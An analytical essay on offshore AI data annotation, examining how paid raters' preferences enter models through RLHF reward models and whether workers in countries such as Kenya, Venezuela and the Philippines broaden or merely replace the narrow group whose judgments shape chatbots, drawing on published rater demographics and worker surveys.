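# Does offshore annotation broaden the judgments that shape AI, or replace one narrow group with another?

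## How paid raters' judgments enter an AI model

In offshore annotation, people in lower-income countries label data and rate model outputs for AI developers based elsewhere. These paid workers, called raters, live in Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela and many other countries, and they rarely work for the developer directly. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for this work.

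Some raters outline cars in photographs, while others compare chatbot answers and pick the better one. Developers then train the chatbot on those choices. This gives raters some influence over how the chatbot talks about politics, religion or good manners, so people disagree about whose judgments it ends up with. How much influence raters have depends first on what happens to their choices afterward.

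### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, but that skill alone does not make it a useful assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a large untuned model an unfinished sentence about who was the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Preference learning, or training a model on human choices between outputs, is one way to fix this. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic method comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

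OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing the replies that a good assistant would give to requests, such as a customer's prompt for a short story. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the partly trained model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them by preference. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

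The rankings served to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts which output raters would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward r. Lambert gives the standard formula that ties these numbers to human choices, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have the same reward, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change it. If 70% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training finds this value by penalizing the reward model for giving a low probability to the choice a rater made. Widening the gap reduces the penalty on the 70 choices out of 100 that went to A and increases it on the 30 that went to B, and the two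 effects balance at about 0.85.

The gap does not show who disagreed with whom. Suppose a pool has raters from two countries, and everyone from one prefers A while everyone from the other prefers B. If 70% of the pool comes from the country that prefers A, the gap is 0.85 in A's favor. With equal numbers from each country it is zero, and with the proportions reversed it is 0.85 in B's favor. But if 70% of the raters in each country prefer A, the gap is 0.85 in A's favor whatever the mix of countries. The make-up of a pool therefore affects the reward model only where the groups in it judge differently, and how often they do is an empirical question.

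Real data contain fewer judgments per comparison than this example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so the reward model had to estimate a typical preference from many similar prompts. When several contractors judged the same material, they agreed about 73% of the time.

Raters take no part in the final stage. The main model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the main model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from the version trained on written answers. Through the reward model, a contractor's preference about one prompt influences replies to prompts that no contractor saw.

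OpenAI's researchers also shaped the judgments used to train the model. They chose contractors partly by how closely the contractors' labels matched their own, wrote the labeling instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

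RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers also train models on written examples and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They commonly buy preference data from vendors, and even a small contract may run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. Some judgments now come from AI feedback, in which a model following written principles rates outputs in place of a person. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

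### Value-laden tasks and other tasks

Raters do more than rank chatbot answers. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) studies workers whose small tasks support voice assistants, self-driving vehicles and connected household objects, and sorts their work into preparing data, verifying outputs and standing in for an algorithm when it can't do the task. To prepare data for speech recognition, for instance, some people record their own voices and others transcribe the recordings and note the background noise (Tubaro, 2025, *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*).

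A value-laden task is one whose answer depends partly on moral, political or cultural judgment. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) mentions both a value-laden task and one that leaves little room for values. Careful workers in Manila and Munich should mark the same pedestrians and bicycles in a traffic image, but separating offensive from acceptable posts on social media calls for what the paper describes as subjective appreciation.

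One worker may handle both factual questions and matters of judgment in an afternoon. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) follows Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who left Venezuela for Colombia and works through the annotation company Appen. Her queue included deciding whether a pictured product was jewelry, clothing or a bag, and tracing trees on a satellite photograph. It also included an assessment on whether social media videos showed any crime or human rights violation, which reasonable people can disagree about. A single rating form can also mix the two. OpenAI's contractors recorded whether an answer satisfied an explicit constraint in the prompt, which is nearly a factual question, and whether it denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice.

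The difficulty of a labeling question doesn't reliably show whether it involves values. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives the example of raters labeling clothes, who have to decide whether the reflection of a shirt in a mirror counts as a shirt. The question is awkward, and raters may well answer it differently, but it isn't a moral question, and the client only has to pick a convention.

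Much offshore annotation involves few value judgments. According to MIT Technology Review, carmakers set off the boom in data labeling when they began investing heavily in self-driving cars, which learn from video in which people have marked the road, vehicles and pedestrians frame by frame. By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labeling platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5. By contrast, about 40 contractors supplied the rankings and written answers for InstructGPT. Venezuela was a major source of human input to AI, but counting workers by country gives almost no information about how much Venezuelans influenced what a chatbot treats as rude or unfair.

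Some offshore tasks, however, depend heavily on value judgments. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenyan employees of Sama reviewed and classified disturbing content to help train ChatGPT's systems. A few dozen people deciding what counts as abuse could affect a model's values more than thousands outlining cars. It is hard to estimate how much offshore work is of each kind, because companies release little information and newspaper accounts such as Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) treat the labelers behind self-driving cars and those behind chatbots as one workforce. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

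### Platforms, outsourcing firms and the move abroad

Developers reach raters in two main ways. A platform offers tasks to registered individuals, who work from home or anywhere else with a connection. It treats them as independent contractors and typically pays by the task, and Silva notes that payment depends on the client's approval of the work. An outsourcing firm employs raters on a client's behalf, often in an office with supervisors. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, who did fieldwork at one such firm's centers in Nairobi and in Gulu, Uganda, report in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024) that firms tend to cost more than platforms but give the client better quality, tighter security and a direct line to managers and workers. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish the two by how workers are managed, with people managing them at outsourcing firms and algorithms managing them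 on platforms.

Platforms and outsourcing firms overlap. Silva classes Appen with the outsourcing firms, although Fuentes uses it as a platform, picking tasks from a queue and earning cents for each. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors on the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, then trained and supervised them closely, much as an outsourcing firm might. Still, the choice between a platform and a firm probably affects whose judgments a developer collects. A platform's raters are whoever signs up and stays, and the pool can change within months when an economy collapses. An outsourcing firm hires people near a particular office and can train them together on the client's instructions.

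The work spread abroad in stages. Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk platform in 2005, and most of its workers were American, with India a distant second. The platform suited all kinds of small jobs but could not guarantee quality. When carmakers came looking for accuracy of 99% or more in 2017, they turned to specialists such as Scale AI, which launched its own worker platform, Remotasks, that year. MIT Technology Review reports that Scale first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya, which had histories of outsourcing, many fluent English speakers and low wages.

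Venezuela's economy was collapsing just as demand for labels grew, and the country had many educated people with computers and internet access. Casilli and colleagues explain that tasks priced in hard currency, even badly paid ones, compared well with local wages that inflation was destroying. Venezuelans came to make up about 75% of the workforce on both Hive Micro and Spare5, and Scale followed its competitors into the country in 2019.

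Outsourcing firms emerged alongside the platforms, with centers in all four countries. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 major firms in Africa alone and traced data work to 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Remotasks later left Kenya, but Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyans who still train and moderate AI systems for low pay.

### What "diverse" has to mean

Whether a group of raters is diverse depends on the group it is compared with, most obviously the staff of an AI laboratory or the American crowdworkers who once did much of this work. OpenAI's contractors, who lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, could be more varied than the company's researchers and still represent only a small part of the world's population. People who disagree about whether these contractors are diverse may agree on all the facts but be comparing them with different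 groups.

Psychologists call the populations they have studied most WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Offshore raters, whom people often describe as non-WEIRD, may still have some of these traits. Moving a rating job from Ohio to Nairobi changes the Western trait and usually the Rich one, but a new rater with a university degree still counts as Educated.

Whether raters are representative depends on the reference population, meaning the people they are supposed to reflect, such as the adults of a country, the users of a product or all of humanity. Ouyang and colleagues list several groups with a stake in a model's behavior, including the organization that trains it, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products and the wider public it affects. These groups can want different things. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI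 picked its customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees. This tilted the customer base toward the company's networks, so even raters who perfectly reflected those customers would have reflected an unusual group.

A skew is a gap between the make-up of the raters and that of a stated reference population. One way to measure it is the representation ratio, which is a group's share of the raters divided by its share of the reference population. A ratio of 1 is proportionate. According to figures cited by Casilli and colleagues, 75% of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the United States and 16% in India. The United States has roughly 4% of the world's people and India roughly 18%, so relative to the world population, Americans had a ratio of about 18 and Indians about 0.9. The Indian ratio is close to proportionate, but it doesn't show whether the Indians on the platform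 resembled other Indians in age, schooling, income or language. For a product meant only for Americans, the same workforce would have had too few Americans.

### Three views

One view is that offshore annotation broadens AI by bringing in judgments from outside the West that laboratories and American crowdworkers would not have supplied. Critics reply that it replaces one narrow group with another, whose members are young, educated, English-speaking and short of money. A third view is that raters' own values hardly enter at all, since raters are paid to apply the client's instructions and lose work if they do not. The first two views assume that some of the raters' values enter the model, but Lambert still lists whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question in the field.

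## The case that offshore annotation broadens whose judgments count

### The argument and who makes it

Preference learning depends on human judgments, and a developer that hires no raters abroad will in practice get them from its own staff or from crowdworkers in the United States. People raised elsewhere judge some things differently from both groups, so hiring them adds judgments that the model would otherwise lack. This argument holds even if offshore raters are not a fair sample of humanity, as long as they differ from the people who would otherwise have done the rating.

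AI feedback still needs people to write the principles that the rating model follows, and those people are often researchers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models, and found at least 13 whose authors did some of the human work themselves, from drafting principles to evaluating outputs. For one, two authors supplied the feedback and two others evaluated the results. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used their own judgment to define a good summary of a Reddit post. They hired labelers because they had limited capacity to compare summaries themselves.

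American crowdworkers are also a realistic alternative, because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, chose them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited only US-based workers on Mechanical Turk. They had tried the platform's general and international workforce and found the data considerably worse, though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They usually spot-checked how well people wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, so fluent English probably counted in the Americans' favor.

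Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some labeling tasks rest on value judgments that a contractor's beliefs, culture and personal history may influence. Their instructions for evaluating answers also reminded contractors that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily the American one, which a Bangladeshi rater is less likely to need to be told.

Stiennon and colleagues give the clearest statement of this case by a developer, in an appendix to their summarization paper. They argue that when human feedback trains models on tasks where people may disagree about the right behavior, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect. This supports offshore annotation only because chatbots affect people almost everywhere. OpenAI made some effort to include such labelers for InstructGPT. It could not legally select contractors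 by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, also want developers to recruit more widely. But they mean methods such as juries, or samples designed to represent a population, which differ greatly from hiring whoever will accept the pay in Manila or Nairobi.

Firms that sell annotation have a commercial interest in arguing that offshore work broadens whose judgments count, because it gives clients a reason besides price to hire in low-wage countries. OpenAI also had an interest, as a buyer of this labor. A published breakdown of who did the rating is better evidence than assurances from the sellers or from OpenAI.

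### What the rater tables show

OpenAI and Anthropic published breakdowns of four groups of raters between 2020 and 2022. Anthropic's "select" workers were those it kept on after reviewing their conversations with its models. Its "general" workers mostly did red teaming, or trying to provoke a model into harmful replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives more detail on the 324 people in the general group.

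| Raters | Survey respondents | Nationality or location | White | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarization (Stiennon and colleagues) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 86% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 89% |
| Anthropic, select workers (Bai and colleagues) | 28 | US-based on Mechanical Turk; not stated for Upwork | 68% | 71% |
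| Anthropic, general workers (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*) | 115 | US-based | 82% | 64% |

The makeup of the annotator pools supports the broadening view. In a wholly American pool, Americans' share is about 25 times their share of the world population. It was about 11 times among OpenAI's summarization raters and about 4 times among the InstructGPT respondents. These figures are rough because Anthropic reported where people lived and OpenAI reported nationality, and a Filipino contractor may live in California. Still, the difference is large, and it came from where the companies chose to hire, since the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers date from the same year.

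The InstructGPT group had a lower share of Americans but was still not proportionate to the world's population. Filipinos' share of the group was roughly 15 times their share of the world's population, while Indians' share, based on one respondent, was about 0.3 times theirs.

Anthropic's American raters didn't mirror the United States either. About two thirds of the general workers had a degree, twice the national figure of 33% cited in the red-teaming paper. One respondent in 115 identified as Hispanic, compared with nearly one in five people nationally. Anyone who objects that offshore raters are unrepresentative has to compare them with this group. On education, however, OpenAI's more international pools were further from the general public, since almost nine in ten respondents had a degree.

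Kirk and colleagues describe the raters across the papers they reviewed as overwhelmingly US-based, aged 25 to 34 and holding master's degrees. The tables only partly support this. Most InstructGPT respondents were not American, 37% of them had a master's degree, and only 14% of Anthropic's select workers had a graduate or professional degree. Anthropic recruited people with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, a badge for good work on the platform that may have been mistaken for a degree.

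Google also published rater tables for an early chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that its crowdworkers might not reflect the chatbot's users. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers. The safety raters included a pool of American crowdworkers.

### Eighteen answers

The InstructGPT percentages are weak evidence because only 19 of OpenAI's 40 or so contractors answered its voluntary survey. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers, so one respondent probably skipped the question. If so, four respondents were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi, three were American, and there was one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. None of the 18 was Kenyan or Venezuelan, although Kenya and Venezuela are two of the countries best known for offshore annotation.

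That leaves about 22 contractors whose nationality is unknown. Americans could have made up anywhere from under 8% of the 40, if none of these contractors were American, to about 63% (25 people), if all of them were. The survey therefore doesn't show whether most of the people who trained InstructGPT came from outside the United States.

Even the regional label is uncertain. Ten respondents listed their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but only four listed their nationality as Filipino, and no other Southeast Asian nationality appears in the results. The published ethnicity categories don't include South Asian, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose, repeats the error when it describes the contractors as based predominantly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%).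 The 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality, and neither figure shows where the contractors lived.

The material the contractors worked with also limited what they could add. OpenAI's software classified about 96% of the instructions in its dataset as English, and the company thought the true share might be 99% or more. OpenAI listed more than 30 other languages in the remainder, but not Filipino or Bengali, so the two largest national groups in the survey seem to have had almost nothing to judge in their countries' main languages.

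Few prompts asked about values directly. Contractors marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as requesting opinionated content and about 1% as requesting a moral judgment. These shares understate the room for cultural differences, because values can also affect how people rate responses to other prompts, such as a request for a joke or a short story. Still, the shares suggest that many of the comparisons were not about values.

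### A few people supply most of the data

A survey counts each rater once, but some raters supply far more of the judgments that a reward model learns from. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Kirk and colleagues note that five people gave half of the feedback for OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web.

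The way companies pay raters helps determine whose judgments count. Anthropic's select group had similar numbers of workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. They were paid by the task, had a reason to finish conversations quickly and tended to accept more work, while Anthropic could pay the Upwork workers by the hour.

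A dataset is easy to broaden when a few people supply most of its judgments. If 20 people supply 80% of the judgments, each supplies 4% on average, so one prolific hire in Dhaka could add as much as dozens of occasional raters in Ohio. But a country's whole contribution may then reflect one person's tastes and habits.

Nobody outside the companies can check which of these happened. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their surveys anonymously, so even Anthropic could not relate workers' demographics to their attacks, according to its red-teaming paper. The four Filipinos who answered OpenAI's survey may have produced a tenth of the InstructGPT rankings or half of them.

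### Whether a few raters can speak for a country

A defender of offshore annotation can argue that it broadens the pool of judgments even though four people cannot represent the Philippines, which has more than 110 million inhabitants. A pool with four Filipinos contains some Filipino judgments, while a pool of Americans or laboratory staff may contain none.

Under the reward formula, a minority of raters can matter without being representative. In the earlier example, 70% of judgments favor answer A over answer B, and A leads by about 0.85. If the developer replaces 4 of every 18 judgments with judgments from new raters, only 30% of which favor A, A's overall share falls to 61% and its lead to about 0.45. A still wins, but by little more than half the previous margin. The calculation is the same whether or not the new raters are typical of their country.

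Typicality does matter if the aim is for the model to reflect what Filipinos think, and whether a few raters are typical depends heavily on the size of the majority. If 95% of a country shares a view, at least three of four people drawn at random will hold it about 99% of the time. If only 60% shares it, that happens less than half the time. A handful of raters can therefore supply what nearly everyone in a country knows or takes for granted, such as which sport people there call football, but they are a poor guide to questions that divide the country, like many about religion or politics. Real raters are an even worse guide because they aren't a random sample.

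New raters change the reward model only if they judge differently from the existing ones. In a relevant OpenAI experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on, so leaving out a fifth of the raters reduced accuracy fairly little.

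This is weak evidence against broadening, though, because the paper does not report a split by nationality. If each group was mixed, the remaining four would still have included people from several countries. Leaving out every rater from Asia would be a much better test, but with 40 contractors it would have been very small.

Whether offshore raters broaden the judgments that shape a model also depends on where the developer would otherwise get feedback, and the alternatives have changed since 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that opening ChatGPT to the public greatly increased the diversity of the people giving feedback, because users in 193 countries could now do so. If that is right, a developer can collect foreign judgments without employing anyone abroad. But the figure counts countries where users can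 give feedback, and does not show how many users do or how much weight OpenAI gives their feedback relative to that of paid raters.

AI feedback is another way to broaden the perspectives a model reflects. Some of Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it to consider non-Western perspectives, as Chalkidis notes. This may change the model's answers, but Anthropic selected the principles internally, and a model's account of a non-Western perspective cannot replace the judgment of someone who has one. The case that offshore annotation broadens judgment is strongest when the only alternative is a homogeneous group of paid raters, which was closer to the situation in 2022 than it is now.

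### What developers have disclosed since 2022

Good documentation was rare even when OpenAI and Anthropic published their tables. Of the 50 papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed, nine documented their raters well, with details such as a demographic breakdown, and most did not describe the workforce at all. Some researchers still rely on figures for a whole platform. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) did not collect its annotators' demographics, and instead cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, which found that men made up 65% of the platform's Indian workers and 45% of its American ones. Such figures are weak evidence of who worked on any particular dataset.

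The large developers have become less open. Chalkidis examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. He applied the same ten questions to each set of documents, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. For OpenAI, he found nothing more on this after the InstructGPT paper.

The other companies disclosed only fragments:

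- Anthropic stated for Claude 3 that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers, and it used similar wording for Claude 4. It had also mentioned adding some non-English human feedback for Claude 2, without giving an amount.
- Google stated for its first Gemini models that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". Chalkidis could not tell whether these included preference data.
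- Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described tests for some of its annotators, but gave neither their number nor their demographics.
- Alibaba gave no information about its annotators for the Qwen models.

Developers may disclose little about their human raters in order to keep secrets from competitors, but Chalkidis puts more weight on other reasons, including a shift of attention to reasoning and other new capabilities and the growing use of model-generated data. Meta stated that models generated most of Llama 3's training data for this stage. If human ratings now make up a smaller part of training, developers may see less reason to describe the people who provide them.

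Journalists have reported since 2023 that developers outsource annotation around the world, mainly to lower-income countries, but developers do not acknowledge this in the documents Chalkidis surveyed. He calls this "labor obfuscation". Of those documents, only the InstructGPT paper lists raters by nationality, and its list is based on 18 answers. Developers may have hired far more widely than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and if so, the case that offshore annotation broadens whose judgments count is stronger today than the published evidence shows. They may equally have hired large numbers of people from a few countries, or moved tasks that involve value judgments back to the United States.

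## The case that it substitutes another narrow group

Critics can doubt that offshore annotation brings in more kinds of people, even if it brings in people from more countries. In their view, the job selects for the same traits wherever a developer sends it. If raters in Nairobi and Caracas are likely to be young graduates who read English and need the money, adding countries adds less variety than a list of nationalities suggests.

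The criticism depends both on raters fitting this description and on youth, schooling or lack of money changing how a person judges a chatbot's answer. Surveys of the workforce can test only the first of these.

### How the job selects people

To work on a platform, a person has to hear of it, understand the instructions, own a phone or computer, have an internet connection good enough to finish tasks, and hold an account that a foreign company can pay into. These requirements tend to exclude the same people. Someone who left school early and lives in a village is less likely to meet each one than a graduate in the capital.

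A degree seems to help people get into this work even when the tasks don't require one. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* describes a survey of more than a thousand people on a large platform for microwork, meaning small paid tasks such as tagging images. About two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, although education had little bearing on which tasks people did and none on what they earned. The World Bank suggests graduates are more likely to know such platforms exist. Equipment was less of an obstacle than one might expect, since nearly half of the workers used a phone, but most of those with five or more years' experience preferred a computer.

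Getting paid can be harder than getting work. Six in ten of the World Bank's respondents received their earnings through digital services such as PayPal, which are awkward to use in some countries. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, quote a worker who had to get a payment card from the post office because the banks would no longer deal with PayPal. In their survey, 120 respondents relied on unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their money into Egypt.

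Workers also have to keep up with competitors. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) found that Venezuelan workers research what clients want, write bits of code and use automatic translators to finish tasks faster. People with technical skills and free time can stay in this market, while those with less time, typically women who look after relatives, fall behind.

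Most of these requirements favor people who are better off, but few people with a good job want tasks that pay less than 15 cents each on average. That leaves people who are educated enough for professional work but don't earn professional pay. Casilli and colleagues, writing about labor and inequality rather than the values of chatbots, describe them as "educated but precarious youth" and conclude that AI producers look for cheap labor in "pools of disadvantage". India has many people in this position. According to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), about 2 million Indians turn 18 each month, and the country has too few skilled jobs for its graduates.

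### Young and educated

Nobody has a list of all raters to sample at random from, so researchers usually post a questionnaire as a paid task and see who answers. Tubaro and her colleagues did this in Spanish and Portuguese on the platform Microworkers between 2020 and 2023, and added some workers from another, Clickworker. Raymond and her colleagues used the same two platforms in 2024, with questions in Arabic. The World Bank asked its questions only in English and set a quota for each region.

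Other surveys reached workers differently. Casilli and colleagues gave questionnaires to employees of small companies in Madagascar that do data work for French clients. Toloka, a labeling platform, surveyed its own workers in 2023 and published the results on its company blog as *Diversity and opportunity in the crowd*, to show off the workers' variety. WageIndicator, which compares wages across countries, collected only 57 responses for *Life After Meta* (2026), all from Kenya. It gathered them through a local association of data labelers during mass layoffs.

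| Workers | Answers | Age | With a degree | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela (Tubaro and colleagues) | 214 | 68% aged 18–34 | 63% | 36% |
| Brazil (Tubaro and colleagues) | 477 | 71% aged 18–34 | 43% | 64% |
| Argentina (Tubaro and colleagues) | 220 | 71% aged 18–34 | 41% | 30% |
| Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | 639 | 74% aged 18–34 | 70% | 24% |
| Madagascar (Casilli and colleagues) | 296 | about 90% under 35 | about 75% | under a third |
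| Kenya (WageIndicator) | 57 | average about 27 | most | about half |
| One microwork platform (World Bank) | over 1,000 | about 60% aged 30 or under | about 67% | 44% |
| Toloka, worldwide (Toloka) | 10,000 | 55% aged 20–30 | about 47% | 36% |

The critics are right that all of these groups include few older workers. Only 2 to 4% of the Latin American respondents were 55 or over, and 1% of Toloka's workers were over 60. The surveys differ in language, platform and year, and some of the samples are poor, but it is very unlikely that they all missed a large number of older workers.

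Degrees are common everywhere, but the share of respondents with one varies a good deal. In Brazil, 44% had gone no further than secondary school. The share also varies between samples from the same country. Casilli and colleagues found from 283 Venezuelan questionnaires that just over half of respondents had a university degree, compared with 63% in the later paper.

The companies in Madagascar supply the computer and the internet connection, which removes two of the obstacles that home workers face. Their employees were still the youngest and best educated in the table, and many had taken the job as a first step into formal employment after university. Providing equipment evidently isn't enough to bring in people with less schooling.

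Young workers often haven't started families. Almost 60% of Toloka's workers and 59% of the Egyptian respondents were single, and about 65% of Toloka's workers had no children. A pool like this contains few people who have raised teenagers or looked after an aging parent, though chatbot users ask about both.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that workers come from a *similar* segment of the population in each country. Women were 64% of respondents in Brazil and 24% in Egypt. The workers' social position also differed, and Tubaro and colleagues explain why. In Argentina, where inflation was eroding the value of wages in pesos, fairly well-off people used platforms to earn dollars, and more than half mainly saved what they earned. In Brazil, the work attracted people on the margins of the labor market, whose household incomes were almost a third below the national average. In Venezuela,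 the crisis was so widespread that engineers and scientists took up the work too. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, surveyed 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries and found that they were better off and more often single than Indian crowdworkers.

Most of these surveys also cover many kinds of work besides rating. Data collection made up 45% of the tasks in the World Bank's survey, and some people on these platforms are paid to like social media posts. The few who compare chatbot answers may be even more educated, as the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were.

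### English-speaking in some countries

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* gives the widest view of language. Its researchers used an experimental method that intercepted people on the web and offered them a questionnaire in 12 languages. They received 7,015 complete responses from 17 countries, including 956 from online gig workers, a category that covers freelance designers and programmers as well as microworkers.

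Among the gig workers, 99% in Kenya answered in English, compared with 80% in India, 74% in the Philippines, 22% in Egypt and 8% in Venezuela. The 956 respondents were spread over 17 countries, so each national figure probably comes from a few dozen answers, but the difference between Kenya and Venezuela is too large to be chance.

A Venezuelan who answers in Spanish may still read English. Only about 3% of Toloka's workers said they spoke no English, while nearly 30% rated their English as advanced. The remaining workers, roughly two thirds, know some English but perhaps not enough to notice that a chatbot's answer is condescending. Companies in Madagascar, a former French colony, serve mostly French clients, so an English-speaking workforce would be of limited use to them.

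Not all offshore annotators speak English, though the people whose judgments matter most to an English-language chatbot probably do. A worker in Caracas can outline pedestrians with the help of a translation tool, but choosing the better of two English short stories takes a much stronger command of the language. Annotators therefore need better English as their tasks depend more on values, at least when the developer collects its comparisons in English.

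Requiring good English affects which countries can contribute. Probably few of Venezuela's many image labelers would have qualified to rate English prose. Kenya, India and the Philippines have many more people who could. In all three, good English tends to come with more schooling, so a test of English is also a rough test of education.

### Urban in some regions

Critics sometimes add that offshore raters live in big cities. The evidence supports this in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 17% of the online gig workers in *Working Without Borders* lived outside the capital and the ten next-largest cities, compared with 54% in South Asia and 64% in Latin America. On the microwork platform that the World Bank surveyed separately, 84% of respondents lived outside their country's capital. Raymond and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of their Egyptian respondents lived in Cairo and Alexandria.

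These categories define "smaller cities" broadly. The World Bank would group India's twelfth-largest city, which has more than two million inhabitants, with small towns. Toloka's figures are easier to interpret because they use population size. Twenty percent of its workers lived in places with fewer than 10,000 people, and almost a quarter lived in cities of more than a million.

Some Indian outsourcing firms have deliberately opened offices in smaller towns. BusinessGhana's *Why AI is being trained in rural India* describes NextWealth, which employs 5,000 people, about 60% of them women, in 11 small-town offices. Hiring there changes where raters live and may bring in women who would not move to Bangalore. It need not change raters' education much, since the same article includes an estimate that 60% of India's graduates come from small towns.

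### Short of money

Precarity means depending on an income that is low, irregular and easily withdrawn. A student who earns pocket money from a platform has a low and irregular income but doesn't depend on it, so the important question is how many raters depend on theirs.

Venezuela, the country journalists have described most often, is an extreme case. Three quarters of the Venezuelans surveyed by Tubaro and colleagues relied on data work as their main source of income, and 68% spent the money mainly on necessities. About a third relied on it as their main source in Brazil and Argentina, and Toloka reported a quarter. The World Bank classed only about 10% of its microworkers as main workers, based on their hours and the share of their income from microwork. It classed 56% as marginal, meaning they worked less than ten hours a week and earned less than a quarter of their income this way.

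Headcounts, however, understate how much of the data comes from precarious workers, because those who depend on the work do more of it. Just over half of the Venezuelans completed more than 20 tasks a month, compared with 11% of the Brazilians. As an illustration, if main workers on the World Bank's platform averaged 25 hours a week, marginal workers 5, and those in between 12, the main workers, who are 10% of the total, would supply about 27% of the hours. These weekly averages are invented, but they fit the World Bank's categories.

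A second income may also be essential to a household. In Egypt, nearly half of respondents had another job, yet three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. They made about $59 a month from platforms on average, when the minimum wage was about $147. Earnings were also irregular. Raymond and colleagues sorted workers by how much their platform income had varied over three months, and the most volatile category was the largest.

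Employment at an outsourcing firm makes the work less irregular, but many workers still worry about money. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, studied an Appen center in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 people label data and moderate content. They earn a fixed wage of about $278 a month, above the regional minimum. Of the 129 who answered the survey, 57% said they worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs, and 5% said they never did. Workers could also lose their jobs for repeatedly missing targets.

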